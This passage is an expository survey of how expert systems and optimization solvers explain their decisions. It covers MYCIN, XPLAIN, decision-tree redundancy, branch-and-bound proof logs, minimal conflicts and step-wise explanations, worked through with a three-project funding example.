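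Clancey had thought of support as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but by 1993 he called it a *design rationale*, a record of what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it, and why somebody changed it. On this view, people can offer any number of rationalizations for or against the same rule, and circumstances affect which ones hold up. He also came to agree with work by Etienne Wenger that a system's transparency depends on how its design fits the practices of the community that uses it, so no system is a "glass box" in itself. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to the students and challenge them to find cases in the clinic that it got wrong, then explain why it had failed.

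The older view works fairly well for the tetracycline rule, because the drug affects teeth the same way whoever asks. But somebody had to choose the age limit, which is 7 in Clancey's 1993 article and 8 in his earlier one. The reason for that choice is not a fact of chemistry. A budget of 10 is also a limit that somebody chose.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares an expert system to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. He argues that the system's justifications are lost when the program is written, because the designers use their medical knowledge to decide what the program should do but record only the decision.

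His test case was the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that helped doctors dose digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. The old version generated explanations by translating its code into English. Its explanation of how it handled high blood calcium included lines such as "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75." Other lines described record-keeping that would mystify doctors, and none explained why calcium mattered.

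In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Their questions fell into three types. Some were about method, such as how the program calculated an amount. Others were about justification, such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The rest were about the meaning of the program's own questions. When it asked if a patient's kidney function was "stable", one person wondered whether that included function that was stable but abnormal. A trace could answer only the questions about method. The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyse the data, so they show that users ask such questions but not how often.

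His solution was to have a program write the Digitalis Advisor and keep a record of how it did so. The program-writer drew on two stores of knowledge. The *domain model* held facts, for example that both extra digitalis and high calcium make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. The *domain principles* held methods, for example that the dose should be lower if a patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. The program-writer started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached "anticipate toxicity", it searched the domain model for conditions that fitted that principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step for each. It saved the whole tree of goals, which XPLAIN used to build its explanations.

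If the doctor typed WHY when the new program asked for the potassium level, it answered that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explained that low potassium and digitalis can push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor typed WHY again at the calcium question, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity with potassium. Swartout could also label steps as bookkeeping, so that the system hid them from doctors but could show them to programmers.

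For the three projects, the same approach would mean storing the reasons for the budget line with it, for example that the grant is 10 and the funder forbids overspending. The system could then give those reasons to anyone who asked about the budget, instead of only reporting that the user had set it.

This approach is limited because a system can only give reasons that somebody has put in. The developer had to enter any numerical weights XPLAIN needed. In one example, it multiplies the dose by 0.8 because of high calcium, and a doctor who asked why it used 0.8 rather than 0.75 would presumably have got no answer. XPLAIN also did not help users who misunderstood the program's questions. Its explanations depended on the saved tree of goals, so they were available only for programs written in this way.

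### Which explanations persuaded auditors

After the early traces, researchers built expert systems that gave *strategic explanations*, which show the system's overall plan for solving a problem. Later they aimed for "deep" explanations, for which a system would also have to work out what the user knows. In their 2020 survey, Čyras and colleagues cite arguments that systems still did too little to justify the individual steps of their reasoning.

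Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared traces, justifications and strategic explanations. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, and the researchers measured how each type of explanation changed the auditors' beliefs about those conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most.

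That fits what Clancey and Swartout thought traces lacked, but 20 people is a small sample, and accepting a conclusion is not the same as understanding it. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply to other fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. A persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion would also do the most damage in those fields. The experiment did not settle whether justifications help people catch mistakes, and later user studies have tested understanding more directly.

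### Conditions that the decision did not need

A trace can be complete and easy to follow and still mislead people about what mattered. Suppose that before any proposal goes to the optimizer, the fund's office rejects it if it is late, costs more than 10 or lacks a signature. A decision tree for this has three questions:

1. Is the proposal late? If yes, reject it. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does it cost more than 10? If yes, reject it. If no, go to question 3.
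3. Does it lack a signature? If yes, reject it. If no, accept it.

The sponsor of project A submits a proposal on time, at a cost of 6, but forgets to sign it. The path through the tree is "not late, not over 10, not signed, so rejected". All three conditions are true, but the missing signature alone was enough for rejection, because the office rejects any unsigned proposal, regardless of its timing or cost.

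Changing the order of the questions doesn't help. If the signature comes first, a proposal whose only fault is lateness or cost gets the long path. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this for any number of checks in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. Whichever check the tree makes first, a "yes" settles the decision, and a "no" leaves the same problem with one check fewer. The tree must therefore be a chain, and its longest path to a rejection contains every check, although the last one alone is enough. With 20 checks, the longest trace would have 20 conditions, 19 of them unnecessary.

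Unnecessary conditions are also common in decision trees learned from data. Izza and colleagues tested trees of at most six levels from Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees. For a dataset of handwritten digits, no paths contained unnecessary conditions, but for a dataset about cars, 86% did, and these conditions made up as much as 80% of a single path. In published examples of "optimal sparse" trees, which researchers had designed to be as simple as possible, between 55% and 75% of the paths were longer than necessary. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five conditions where two would be enough.

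Izza and colleagues treat short explanations as the mark of an interpretable system, which is questionable because a few extra conditions may do no harm. The sponsor of A, for example, would probably still spot the missing signature. Their medical example is more worrying, since unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. They also provide algorithms that remove such conditions in negligible time. These algorithms work because the tree is explicit, but the user needs them as well as the tree.

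Ordered lists of rules, in which the first rule that matches decides the result, can be worse. *No silver bullet* (2023) gives an example with six yes-or-no inputs, where rule 2 decides the case. Rule 2 has three conditions, but they don't guarantee the result, because different values for two other inputs would make an earlier rule match first. A correct explanation with no unnecessary conditions drops one of the three and adds one that isn't in rule 2. A trace that reports "rule 2 applied" is therefore accurate, but it doesn't identify conditions that were sufficient for the result.

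The question "Why not a different result?" is even harder to answer. The same article proves that, for such lists, finding out whether any change to the inputs would alter the result is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Fast methods exist for decision trees, but the article argues that most people could not do the bookkeeping by hand. It reports no experiment with people to support this.

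Following the path through a decision tree is not enough to understand its decision, even when the tree has only three questions and appears to meet every premise of the transparency argument. The path does not show which condition settled the decision and which ones happened to come before it.

### When a trace is enough

Traces work well for questions about the system's steps. A doctor who suspects a typing error can use HOW to follow a strange conclusion back to the question that was answered wrongly. A programmer can find a faulty rule the same way.

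Explicit rules are also enough when they need no further justification. Clancey points out that some of MYCIN's rules, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, rest on definitions or common knowledge, and for these it is enough to say so. Rules set by someone with authority can be similar. If the office requires a signature, "you did not sign" answers the sponsor's question and shows what to do, at least if the sponsor accepts the requirement.

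For the three projects, the trace is an adequate answer to "Why not A?" It could also justify the whole choice, because the two rules have to eliminate only seven other sets of projects. With 20 projects, they would have to eliminate more than a million, and the trace would be too long for anyone to read in full.

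## Search records and machine-checked proofs

Solvers avoid such long traces by rejecting many sets at once. For models with whole-number choices, they mostly use *branch and bound*. The record of this search is far shorter than the list of all sets, so it seems a better candidate for an explanation.

The solver first drops the all-or-nothing condition, so that it may buy part of a project. The greedy method easily solves this *relaxed* problem. The best relaxed value is a ceiling for the real problem, since the relaxed problem still allows every set of whole projects. If the relaxed answer includes a fraction of some project, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one without that project and one with all of it, and relaxes each in turn. It closes a case when the case's ceiling is no higher than the value of the best set found so far, when the relaxed answer contains only whole projects,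 or when no selection in that case fits the budget.

### The complete record for the three projects

| Step | Case | Best relaxed answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All sets | A and four fifths of B, worth 16.4 | No set is worth more than 16, so split on B |
| 2 | Without B | A and four fifths of C, worth 15.6 | No set here is worth more than 15, so leave it for now |
| 3 | With B | B and five sixths of A, worth 16.33 | No set here is worth more than 16, so split on A |
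| 4 | With B, without A | B and C, worth 15 | Only whole projects, so keep this set |
| 5 | With B and A | None, because A and B cost 11 | Close the case |

The solver can round the ceilings down because every set of whole projects has a whole-number worth. After step 5, only the case without B is open. Its ceiling is 15 and the solver already has a set worth 15, so the search ends.

A reader can check all five steps with a calculator, but no single step gives the reason the optimizer left out A, so the reader has to assemble it. Sets that contain both A and B fall under step 5. A alone and A with C fall under step 2, which is about leaving out B, and the solver never computes that A alone is worth 10. Step 2 doesn't rule out a tie, because a ceiling of 15 allows a set that contains A to be worth exactly 15. The eight-row table shows that no such set exists, but the solver didn't need to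 check, because it only had to return one optimal answer.

The record also depends on the order of the search, even though the order doesn't change A's actual shortcoming. If the solver had finished the case without B before starting the case with B, it would have needed nine steps instead of five, and one of them would have been "A alone, worth 10".

Freuder's complaint that search traces explain poorly was about this kind of search, called *backtracking*, but he thinks *local search* is even worse. A local search starts from some solution and keeps making small changes, so its trace is a run of improvements interrupted by "some other random thing". Suppose a local search starts from A alone. Adding B or C exceeds the budget, and swapping A for B or C lowers the worth from 10 to 8 or 7. The search can reach B and C only by first accepting a lower worth, for example by swapping A for B at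 random and then adding C. It would then be accurate to say that A dropped out because the program randomly replaced it with B.

Freuder does report one success with traces. In 1996, he and a colleague gave a program enough extra deduction to solve logic puzzles without search, and its traces were reasonably similar to the answers at the back of puzzle booklets. So the trouble with traces comes mainly from search, which most solvers need.

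### Learned clauses

Solvers also produce something closer to reasons. When a modern solver reaches a dead end, it works out which of its choices caused the failure and adds a condition, called a *learned clause* or *nogood*, that forbids the combination. After step 5, for example, a solver could record "not both A and B". If it tried A with C, it could also record "not both A and C". These two clauses are most of the answer to "Why not A?", because choosing A means giving up both other projects.

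That example is unusually readable. In a large problem, a clause may forbid a combination of dozens of choices, and solvers routinely delete clauses to save memory, keeping those that help the search. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns write in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020) that learned clauses can count as explanations of failure, but that their purpose is to speed up the solver's deductions, not to inform people. Freuder likewise describes much of the research on explaining failure as programs explaining dead ends to themselves, though he thinks some of it could be repurposed for users.

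### What a proof log contains

An optimality claim says that a solution reaches a certain value and that no solution does better. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes how the first part is easier to check than the second. In the three-project example, it is easy to check that B and C are worth 15, but readers have only the solver's verdict that no set is worth 16. Pandey's example is a circuit in the AES encryption standard. Since 2001, researchers have published nine gate counts for it, lowering the record from 108 to 88. Nobody has published a lower bound for that measure, so nobody can say whether 88 is close to the minimum.

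In *proof logging*, the solver writes a file of deductions as it searches. Each deduction must follow from the model and the earlier entries, and the last one is the conclusion. A separate program, the *checker*, then confirms every entry. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) says that people then have to trust the checker and not the solver. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it doesn't search for anything.

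For models with whole-number choices, Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, proposed a format that flattens the branch-and-bound tree into a list. The solver introduces each case as an assumption and removes the assumption once it has dealt with both alternatives. In that style, a proof that no set is worth more than 15 takes ten lines:

| Line | Statement | Why it follows | Assumes |
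|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x_B = 0 | Assumption | |
| 2 | Worth ≤ 15.6 | 1.4 × budget constraint, plus 1.6 × (x_A ≤ 1), plus line 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Worth ≤ 15 | Round down line 2 | 1 |
| 4 | x_B = 1 | Assumption | |
| 5 | x_A = 0 | Assumption | |
| 6 | Worth ≤ 15 | At most 8 from B and 7 from C | 5 |
| 7 | x_A = 1 | Assumption | |
| 8 | Impossible | A and B cost 11, and the budget is 10 | 4, 7 |
| 9 | Worth ≤ 15 | Lines 6 and 8 cover both values of x_A | 4 |
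| 10 | Worth ≤ 15 | Lines 3 and 9 cover both values of x_B | none |

Line 2 is the only one that needs real arithmetic. Multiplying the budget constraint by 1.4 gives 8.4x_A + 7x_B + 7x_C ≤ 14. Adding 1.6x_A ≤ 1.6 and x_B ≤ 0 gives 10x_A + 8x_B + 7x_C ≤ 15.6, and the left-hand side is the objective. The checker only has to do the sums, so the log need not say where 1.4 came from. (It is C's worth per unit of cost.)

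Apart from assumptions, every line in the list comes from adding up multiples of earlier lines, rounding, or merging two cases that cover every possibility. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that the format allows only these steps so that people can be highly confident in the checking. The list omits steps 1 and 3 of the search because no later line uses their ceilings. Cheung and colleagues supply a tool that removes such unnecessary lines.

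If the user could buy parts of projects, a single line like line 2 would prove the best value. When projects must be bought whole, Cheung and colleagues warn that a short proof may not exist.

### What a checked proof guarantees, and how big it gets

Proof logging catches solver mistakes. Commercial solvers use rounded arithmetic and contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code. According to *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), proof logging showed that Gurobi had wrongly claimed optimality nine times, on four problems. It also exposed four wrong results from an exact-arithmetic version of the solver SCIP.

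The annual competition for SAT solvers, which handle problems made up entirely of true-or-false variables, has required proof logs for years. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) describes how the practice is now spreading to constraint programming and planning. Writing the log usually takes little extra time. In the experiments of *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025), it added a median of 19% to the solving time, although a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long. The checker finished only 485 of 695 proofs and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

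Pandey's proofs about small circuits had a median size of 1.1 megabytes. The refutations in *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) total 5.5 terabytes. A 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers a, b and c, such as 3, 4 and 5, where a² + b² = c²) took up more than 200 terabytes. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), checking it took about four years of processor time.

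The largest known proof log appears to be the one Heule (2017) produced in *Schur Number Five*. The paper answers a century-old question about how far you can colour the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with five colours without giving a, b and a + b the same colour. The answer is 160. A computer can find a colouring up to 160 in less than a minute, but proving that none reaches 161 produced more than two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of deductions, which took about 36 years of processor time to check, spread over many machines. With two colours the answer is 4, and the proof fits in a few lines. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

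The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the model that the solver received. A checker would accept all ten lines above even if the cost of A had been mistyped. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) points out that nobody can formally guarantee that the model captures the original question. *RPX* (2026), a system that certifies rewritten versions of optimization models, has the same limit, because checking the model against its description in words is a separate task.

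### How a proof differs from an explanation

In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) compare solvers' proofs with step-wise explanations because they want to convert the proofs into short steps that people can follow. Both are chains of fairly simple deductions, but they differ in what each deduction starts from and what it produces.

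An explanation for a user should start from the constraints that the user wrote, but a proof log starts from the solver's version of them. Before solving, software translates the user's constraints into simpler ones that the solver supports, often adding variables. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose that two jobs share a machine and start at times x and y. The first takes 4 hours and the second takes 6, so the user writes "x + 4 ≤ y or y + 6 ≤ x". The translation may add a yes-or-no variable, a₁, that is 1 only if the first job goes first. The proof log could then contain the line "a₁ = 0, or x ≠ 3, or y ≠ 2". This line is correct, since a first job that starts at 3 cannot precede a second job that starts at 2, but it uses a variable that the user has never seen.

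The example also shows that solver steps and explanation steps produce different things. Solvers derive clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Clauses can be long, but they are useful in a proof because later steps can reuse them. In the explanations that Bleukx and colleagues want, each step derives simple facts about single variables, such as "this Sudoku cell is a 4", from a few of the user's constraints and the facts already known.

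The ten-line proof does well on the first point because it uses only the user's budget and projects, but it does badly on the second. Line 2 is an inequality about all three projects at once, and no line establishes the simple fact that A is excluded.

### Does a proof of optimality explain the choice?

Philosophers have long distinguished proofs that show *that* something is true from proofs that show *why*. Aristotle called them demonstrations "of the fact" and "of the reasoned fact", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008). The ancient commentator Proclus held that proofs by contradiction never show why. Proofs that no better solution exists often work by contradiction, assuming that there is one and deriving something impossible in each case.

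There is still a good argument that a proof of optimality does show why. The optimizer chose B and C only because no other affordable set is worth more, and the ten lines derive exactly that from the costs, the worths and the budget. There may be no further reason to find. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, gives the example 7678 × 3706 = 28,454,668. The multiplication proves the result, and it is hard to imagine what else there would be to explain. Similarly, if the costs and worths of 30 projects follow no pattern, there may be nothing to explain about the best set beyond the proof that it is best.

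Dowek's own definition, however, counts against most solver proofs. He holds that an explanation proves a general statement for all its cases at once and then applies it to the case in hand. Long multiplication proves that 12345679 × 36 = 444444444, but the row of fours still looks like a coincidence. The explanation is that 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 and 36 is 9 × 4, so replacing the 4 with any other digit gives a row of that digit. The 1976 proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map) checks 1,482 maps one by one. Dowek thinks that so many successful checks need an explanation and do not provide one. He accepts that there is no sharp boundary, and that a proof with two cases could still be explanatory.

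The three projects have a two-case proof of this kind:

- Any affordable set with A is worth 10, because A leaves 4 units and every other project costs 5.
- Without A, the user can afford both B and C, which are worth 15.

The first case covers every set containing A at once, and would still do so with 30 projects if every project other than A cost more than 4. The solver did not use this argument. It split on B first only because the relaxed solution included a fraction of B.

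The ten lines are also little help to a user who wants to predict what the optimizer would do with another budget. With a budget of 9, every line remains true, but the user can't tell from the list that A would win. With a budget of 11, a persistent reader could at least notice that line 8 fails.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory, and some, such as Resnik and Kushner, argue that it depends on the context. That seems right for optimizers. A checked proof completely answers a planner who asks whether the search missed something better, but when the sponsor of A asks why A lost, the proof mostly just provides material for an explanation.

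### Trust without understanding

The mathematician Timothy Gowers called the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples "the most disgusting proof ever". Heule, who produced it with two colleagues, recounted this in Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) and replied that mathematicians "overvalue understanding and undervalue trust". He argued that no living mathematician understands all of mathematics, so mathematicians already build on results that others have checked.

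His point applies to many users of optimizers. A checked proof would settle the worry of the production planners in Heider and colleagues' survey, and they would not need to read the proof.

Mathematicians nevertheless kept looking for a proof that shows why four colours are enough, long after they accepted that the theorem was true. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) takes this as evidence that people want more from a proof than certainty. The sponsor of A also wants more than certainty, for more practical reasons. A verified proof gives the sponsor good grounds to believe that no better set exists in the model, but it doesn't help them spot a wrong price or argue for a different budget.

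Readers can have good reason to believe a result even when they have no proof to learn from. In the work on tournaments, each proof was checked and then deleted, and only a *hash*, a short code that identifies the file, was published. It is also possible to understand a comparison without having reason to believe that the chosen solution is the best. With 30 projects, a user could understand why one set beats A and still have no grounds for believing that it beats the other billion sets.

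## Naming the constraints that rule out an alternative

Software can answer the sponsor's "Why not A?" directly by building a problem that has no solution. It adds the constraint "fund A" to the model, requires a result at least as good as the optimizer's, and finds which constraints conflict.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, use this method on models with whole-number choices. For the three projects, the new problem has three constraints on top of the all-or-nothing condition:

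- *Fund A*: x_A = 1
- *Budget*: 6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C ≤ 10
- *Worth*: 10x_A + 8x_B + 7x_C ≥ 15

There is no objective any more, because the worth constraint stands in for it. No set of projects meets all three constraints.

The worth constraint is "at least 15" rather than "more than 15" so that ties count as solutions. If a fourth project had the same figures as C and its sponsor asked "Why not mine?", B and the fourth project would solve the new problem, and the software could report the tie.

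Other questions translate in much the same way. The program enforces something the solution lacks, vetoes something it contains, or both. For "Why C rather than A?", it enforces A and vetoes C. In one of the paper's examples, a project with 30 activities takes at least 43 time units, and a user asks why activity 24 does not finish before time 41. The program requires activity 24 to finish by time 40 and the whole project by time 43, then looks for the reasons this is impossible.

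### Finding a minimal conflict

A *minimal conflict* is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, although removing any one of them lets the rest hold. It is also called a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) or an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS). The simplest way to find one is the *deletion filter*, which leaves out one constraint at a time and checks whether the others can hold together. If they still can't, it discards that constraint for good; otherwise, it puts the constraint back.

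| Constraint left out | Can the others hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fund A* | Yes, with B and C | Put it back |
| *Budget* | Yes, with A and B, worth 18 | Put it back |
| *Worth* | Yes, with A alone | Put it back |

All three constraints stay, so together they are the minimal conflict. The fund cannot support A, keep to its budget and still get projects worth 15.

One pass through the list is enough because removing constraints never creates a conflict, so a constraint found to be necessary stays necessary after later deletions.

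The deletion filter makes one check per constraint, which is slow if the model has thousands. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) speeds up the search by splitting the constraints into two halves and checking whether the first half contains a conflict by itself. If it does, the algorithm ignores the second half. Otherwise, it holds the first half fixed while it finds which constraints it needs from the second, then holds those fixed while it searches the first. Each of these searches also works by halving. Locating one constraint among 1,000 takes about ten halvings, so finding a conflict of three constraints takes a few dozen checks instead of 1,000.

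Junker's method became the basis of the explanation feature in a major commercial constraint tool, which companies used in many product configurators (programs that help customers put together something like a car). Rodler formally proved the method correct much later, in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), partly because many debugging tools depend on it.

### Two conflicts, both correct

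Suppose the fund also has a rule that it must support at least two projects. The optimizer still chooses B and C, but the deletion filter now tests four constraints, and its result depends on the order in which it tests them.

The filter always keeps *Fund A* and *Budget*. If it tests *Worth* before *Two projects*, it discards *Worth* because the other three constraints conflict without it. If it tests *Two projects* first, it discards that constraint and keeps *Worth*.

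| Minimal conflict | In words | What the sponsor of A might try |
|---|---|---|
| *Fund A*, *Budget*, *Two projects* | A leaves no money for a second project, and the fund must support two | Ask for an exception to the rule |
| *Fund A*, *Budget*, *Worth* | A leaves no money for a second project, and A alone is worth less than 15 | Argue that A is worth more |

Both explanations are correct, and neither includes an unnecessary constraint. One attributes A's rejection to a policy and the other to the objective. But a sponsor who sees only one may waste a lot of effort. If the fund waived the two-project rule, A would still lose to B with C. If the sponsor persuaded the fund that A was worth 20, the rule would still exclude it. As with the order of MYCIN's questions, the explanation the user gets depends on the order in which somebody entered the constraints.

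The second conflict is also misleading about A's status. Lera-Leri and colleagues take a conflict that includes the worth constraint to mean that the alternative is allowed but worse, and a conflict without it to mean that the alternative is impossible. The two-project rule makes every set containing A impossible, but the solver may still return the conflict that includes *Worth*. A program could avoid this mistake by first checking, without the worth constraint, whether the model allows A.

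A sponsor might prefer to know what would have to give way. A *correction set* is a set of constraints whose removal lets all the others hold, with nothing in it that could have stayed. There are three here:

- *Fund A* (give up on A)
- *Budget* (spend more than 10)
- *Worth* and *Two projects* together (accept a single project worth 10)

Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, describe how correction sets and minimal conflicts are related. A correction set must contain at least one constraint from every minimal conflict. *Budget* is in both conflicts, so removing it is enough, but *Worth* is in only one, so *Two projects* must be removed with it. Likewise, a minimal conflict must contain at least one constraint from every correction set. Taking one from each gives *Fund A*, *Budget* and either *Worth* or *Two projects*, which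 are the two minimal conflicts. A program that has found all the sets of one kind can therefore compute the other kind.

O'Sullivan, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2007), in *Representative Explanations for Over-Constrained Problems*, argue that a single conflict misleads people in just this way. Their example is a customer with 3,000 to spend on extras for a car. A roof rack, a convertible top and a CD player cost 500 each, leather seats cost 2,600, and a convertible cannot have a roof rack. The customer wants everything, and there are four minimal conflicts:

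- roof rack, convertible
- budget, roof rack, leather seats
- budget, convertible, leather seats
- budget, CD player, leather seats

A customer who sees only the second of these may drop the roof rack and expect that to solve the problem, but the leather seats still don't fit the budget with either of the other extras.

O'Sullivan and colleagues would rather show people what they can have and what they must give up. The car example has five such combinations, and larger problems can have exponentially many, so they pick a *representative* selection. Every constraint that the customer could keep appears at least once among the things kept, and every constraint that might have to go appears at least once among the things given up. For the car, three combinations are enough:

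| Keep | Give up |
|---|---|
| Convertible, CD player, leather seats | Budget, roof rack |
| Budget, roof rack, CD player | Convertible, leather seats |
| Budget, leather seats | Roof rack, convertible, CD player |

They prove that the selection never needs more combinations than the user has constraints. Finding such a selection is still NP-hard, and they did not test whether customers make better choices with it.

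### Who should choose the conflict

Software that shows only one conflict needs a way to choose it. Junker lets the user rank the constraints so that the explanation contains the most important ones. With the deletion filter, the least important constraints are tested first, because the filter discards each constraint it tests if the remaining ones still conflict. A fund that ranks its policies above its objective would always show the sponsor of A the conflict with the two-project rule.

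However, the method accepts anyone's ranking, so a model owner who ranks the constraints can partly control what affected people learn without telling them anything false. A fund might prefer "our rules require two projects" to "we think your project is worth 10" because the first sounds less like a judgement someone could dispute. When there are only two conflicts, showing both is the fair choice.

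Jussien and Ouis (2001), in *User-friendly explanations for constraint programming*, leave more of the decision to the user. In their example, Michael, Peter and Alan are planning a seminar over four half-days. Peter and Alan will each present to Michael, and Michael will present to each of them. Michael wants to hear both of them before he presents, wants to avoid the last half-day, and doesn't want to present to both at the same time. No timetable satisfies all of this, and the solver's explanation is a list of nine constraints in algebra. (The deletion filter would cut the list to eight. One of the nine keeps Alan's talk off the last half-day, but Alan's talk has to come before Michael's anyway.)

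Few people could read that list, so the developer sorts the constraints into a tree with plain labels, and the software replaces each constraint with a label the particular user understands. Michael sees his three wishes and a general label for everything else. The room manager sees only that the conference has a problem.

In the demonstration, Michael then chooses what to give up. He first drops his wish to hear the others before he presents, but there is still no timetable. He then agrees to the last half-day, which makes a timetable possible. When the software offers to restore his wishes, he takes back the first one and still gets a timetable. Only the second concession was necessary, but he couldn't have known that from the explanation.

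The tree depends on the developer's labels. Jussien and Ouis assume that every problem's constraints can be arranged in such a tree; they looked for a counterexample and found none. The labels make the constraints readable but don't give the reasons behind them, such as why Michael wants to avoid the last half-day.

### When a conflict is too large, or too small

Real conflicts can contain many constraints, and looking for the smallest conflict doesn't seem to help much. Lera-Leri and colleagues compared the conflicts that the commercial solver CPLEX returns quickly with the smallest possible ones. The two were the same size in about 70% of cases, and the smallest was shorter by more than two constraints in only 7%. Finding the smallest took 40,000 times as long on average.

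A less discussed problem is that a conflict can be short and still explain little, because it lists the constraints that clash but not how they clash. The conflict for the three projects is easy to follow because the reader can do the arithmetic. With 30 projects, the conflict would still have only three constraints (fund A, keep to the budget, and match the best worth), but to see why they clash, the reader would have to rule out every set that contains A. The explanation would be nearly useless to anyone who didn't already trust the solver.

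### Small steps to a contradiction

*Step-wise explanations* show how constraints conflict through a chain of small deductions. The idea goes back to Sqalli and Freuder's 1996 puzzle program, which used inference rules written for logic puzzles, each with a ready-made sentence to explain it. Bogaerts and colleagues generalised the idea to any combination of constraints.

In their definition, a step has three parts: facts the reader already knows, constraints, and one or more new facts that follow from them. A good step contains no unnecessary facts or constraints. To find such steps, the program uses the same method that answers "Why not A?" To explain why a fact follows, it adds the opposite of that fact to everything known so far. The result has no solution, and each of its minimal conflicts corresponds to one explanation without redundant parts.

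For "Why not A?", without the two-project rule, the chain has three steps. The reader starts by supposing that the fund supports A.

| Step | Known facts | Constraint | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fund supports A | *Budget* | No B, because A and B cost 11 |
| 2 | The fund supports A | *Budget* | No C, because A and C cost 11 |
| 3 | No B and no C | *Worth* | Impossible, because the worth is at most 10 |

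(The program would merge steps 1 and 2, since it draws every conclusion it can from the same facts and constraint at once.)

This is probably the best answer to "Why not A?" so far. It covers every set that contains A, it uses only the user's own constraints and the value to beat, and a reader can check each line in their head. It also explains the two conflicts. If the fund has the two-project rule, the first two steps stay the same, and either *Worth* or *Two projects* can complete the chain. The sponsor can see that A fails because it leaves no money for anything else, whichever constraint then rules it out.

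There are usually many possible chains, so the program needs a measure of how easy a step is. For logic puzzles, Bogaerts and colleagues use a score in which lower means easier:

score = base + (number of known facts) + 5 × (number of constraints)

The base is 0 for a step that uses a single built-in rule of the puzzle, such as "each person chose exactly one sauce", 100 for a step that combines several built-in rules, and 100 per clue for a step that uses clues. A step that applies one built-in rule to three known facts therefore scores 8, while a step with a clue scores at least 105. Without the base, the three steps for A score 6, 6 and 7, and a single step from "the fund supports A" to "impossible" would score 11 because it uses one fact and two constraints.

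They based these numbers on what they noticed while working with puzzles, for example, that nobody ever needed to combine two clues. They did not measure how hard people found the steps, but other researchers have since studied which steps people prefer.

They tried the program on nine puzzles from a booklet and a harder one about pasta, sent to them by someone who had got stuck on it. The booklet puzzles took between 110 and 122 steps each, and fewer than a fifth of the steps involved a clue. The program needed between 15 minutes and a few hours per puzzle, and it was not guaranteed to find the step with the lowest score. Gamba and colleagues later found a way to compute that step directly and cut the running time by up to 56% on average.

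Some steps were still too hard to follow, so the program can break them down further. In the pasta puzzle, one step concludes from a clue and three known facts that the farfalle does not cost $8. To explain this step, the program assumes that the farfalle does cost $8 and reaches a contradiction with the clue after four easy deductions. These nested explanations averaged between two and four steps, and the program found one for every step that combined a clue with built-in rules.

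Step-wise explanations work well for problems that people could solve by pure deduction. Logic puzzles are designed to be solved that way, but choosing projects is not. If there were 30 projects and many cost only 1 or 2, funding A would no longer exclude any one of them, so steps 1 and 2 would disappear. The chain could shrink to a single step, that *Fund A*, *Budget* and *Worth* cannot all hold, which only repeats the conflict.

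### Turning a solver's proof into steps

Finding the steps one at a time is slow because each step requires many solver runs. Bleukx and colleagues start instead from the solver's proof log. Their software converts the log in stages:

1. It removes every line that derives something about a variable the solver's software added. Later lines that relied on it cite its reasons directly.
2. It replaces the solver's simplified constraints with the user's original ones.
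3. It drops lines that nothing later depends on.
4. It removes lines that derive something about more than one variable, as in stage 1.
5. Optionally, it looks for a minimal conflict behind each remaining line, so that the line cites no unnecessary reasons.

They illustrate this with four tasks, a, b, c and d, which must all start between time 0 and time 6. Tasks a and c share a machine and take 3 and 4 hours. Task b must wait for a to finish, and d must wait for c. (Tasks b and d also share a machine, but that turns out not to matter.) No schedule works, and the solver's proof takes 14 lines. The basic conversion shortens it to five steps, and the optional stage leaves three:

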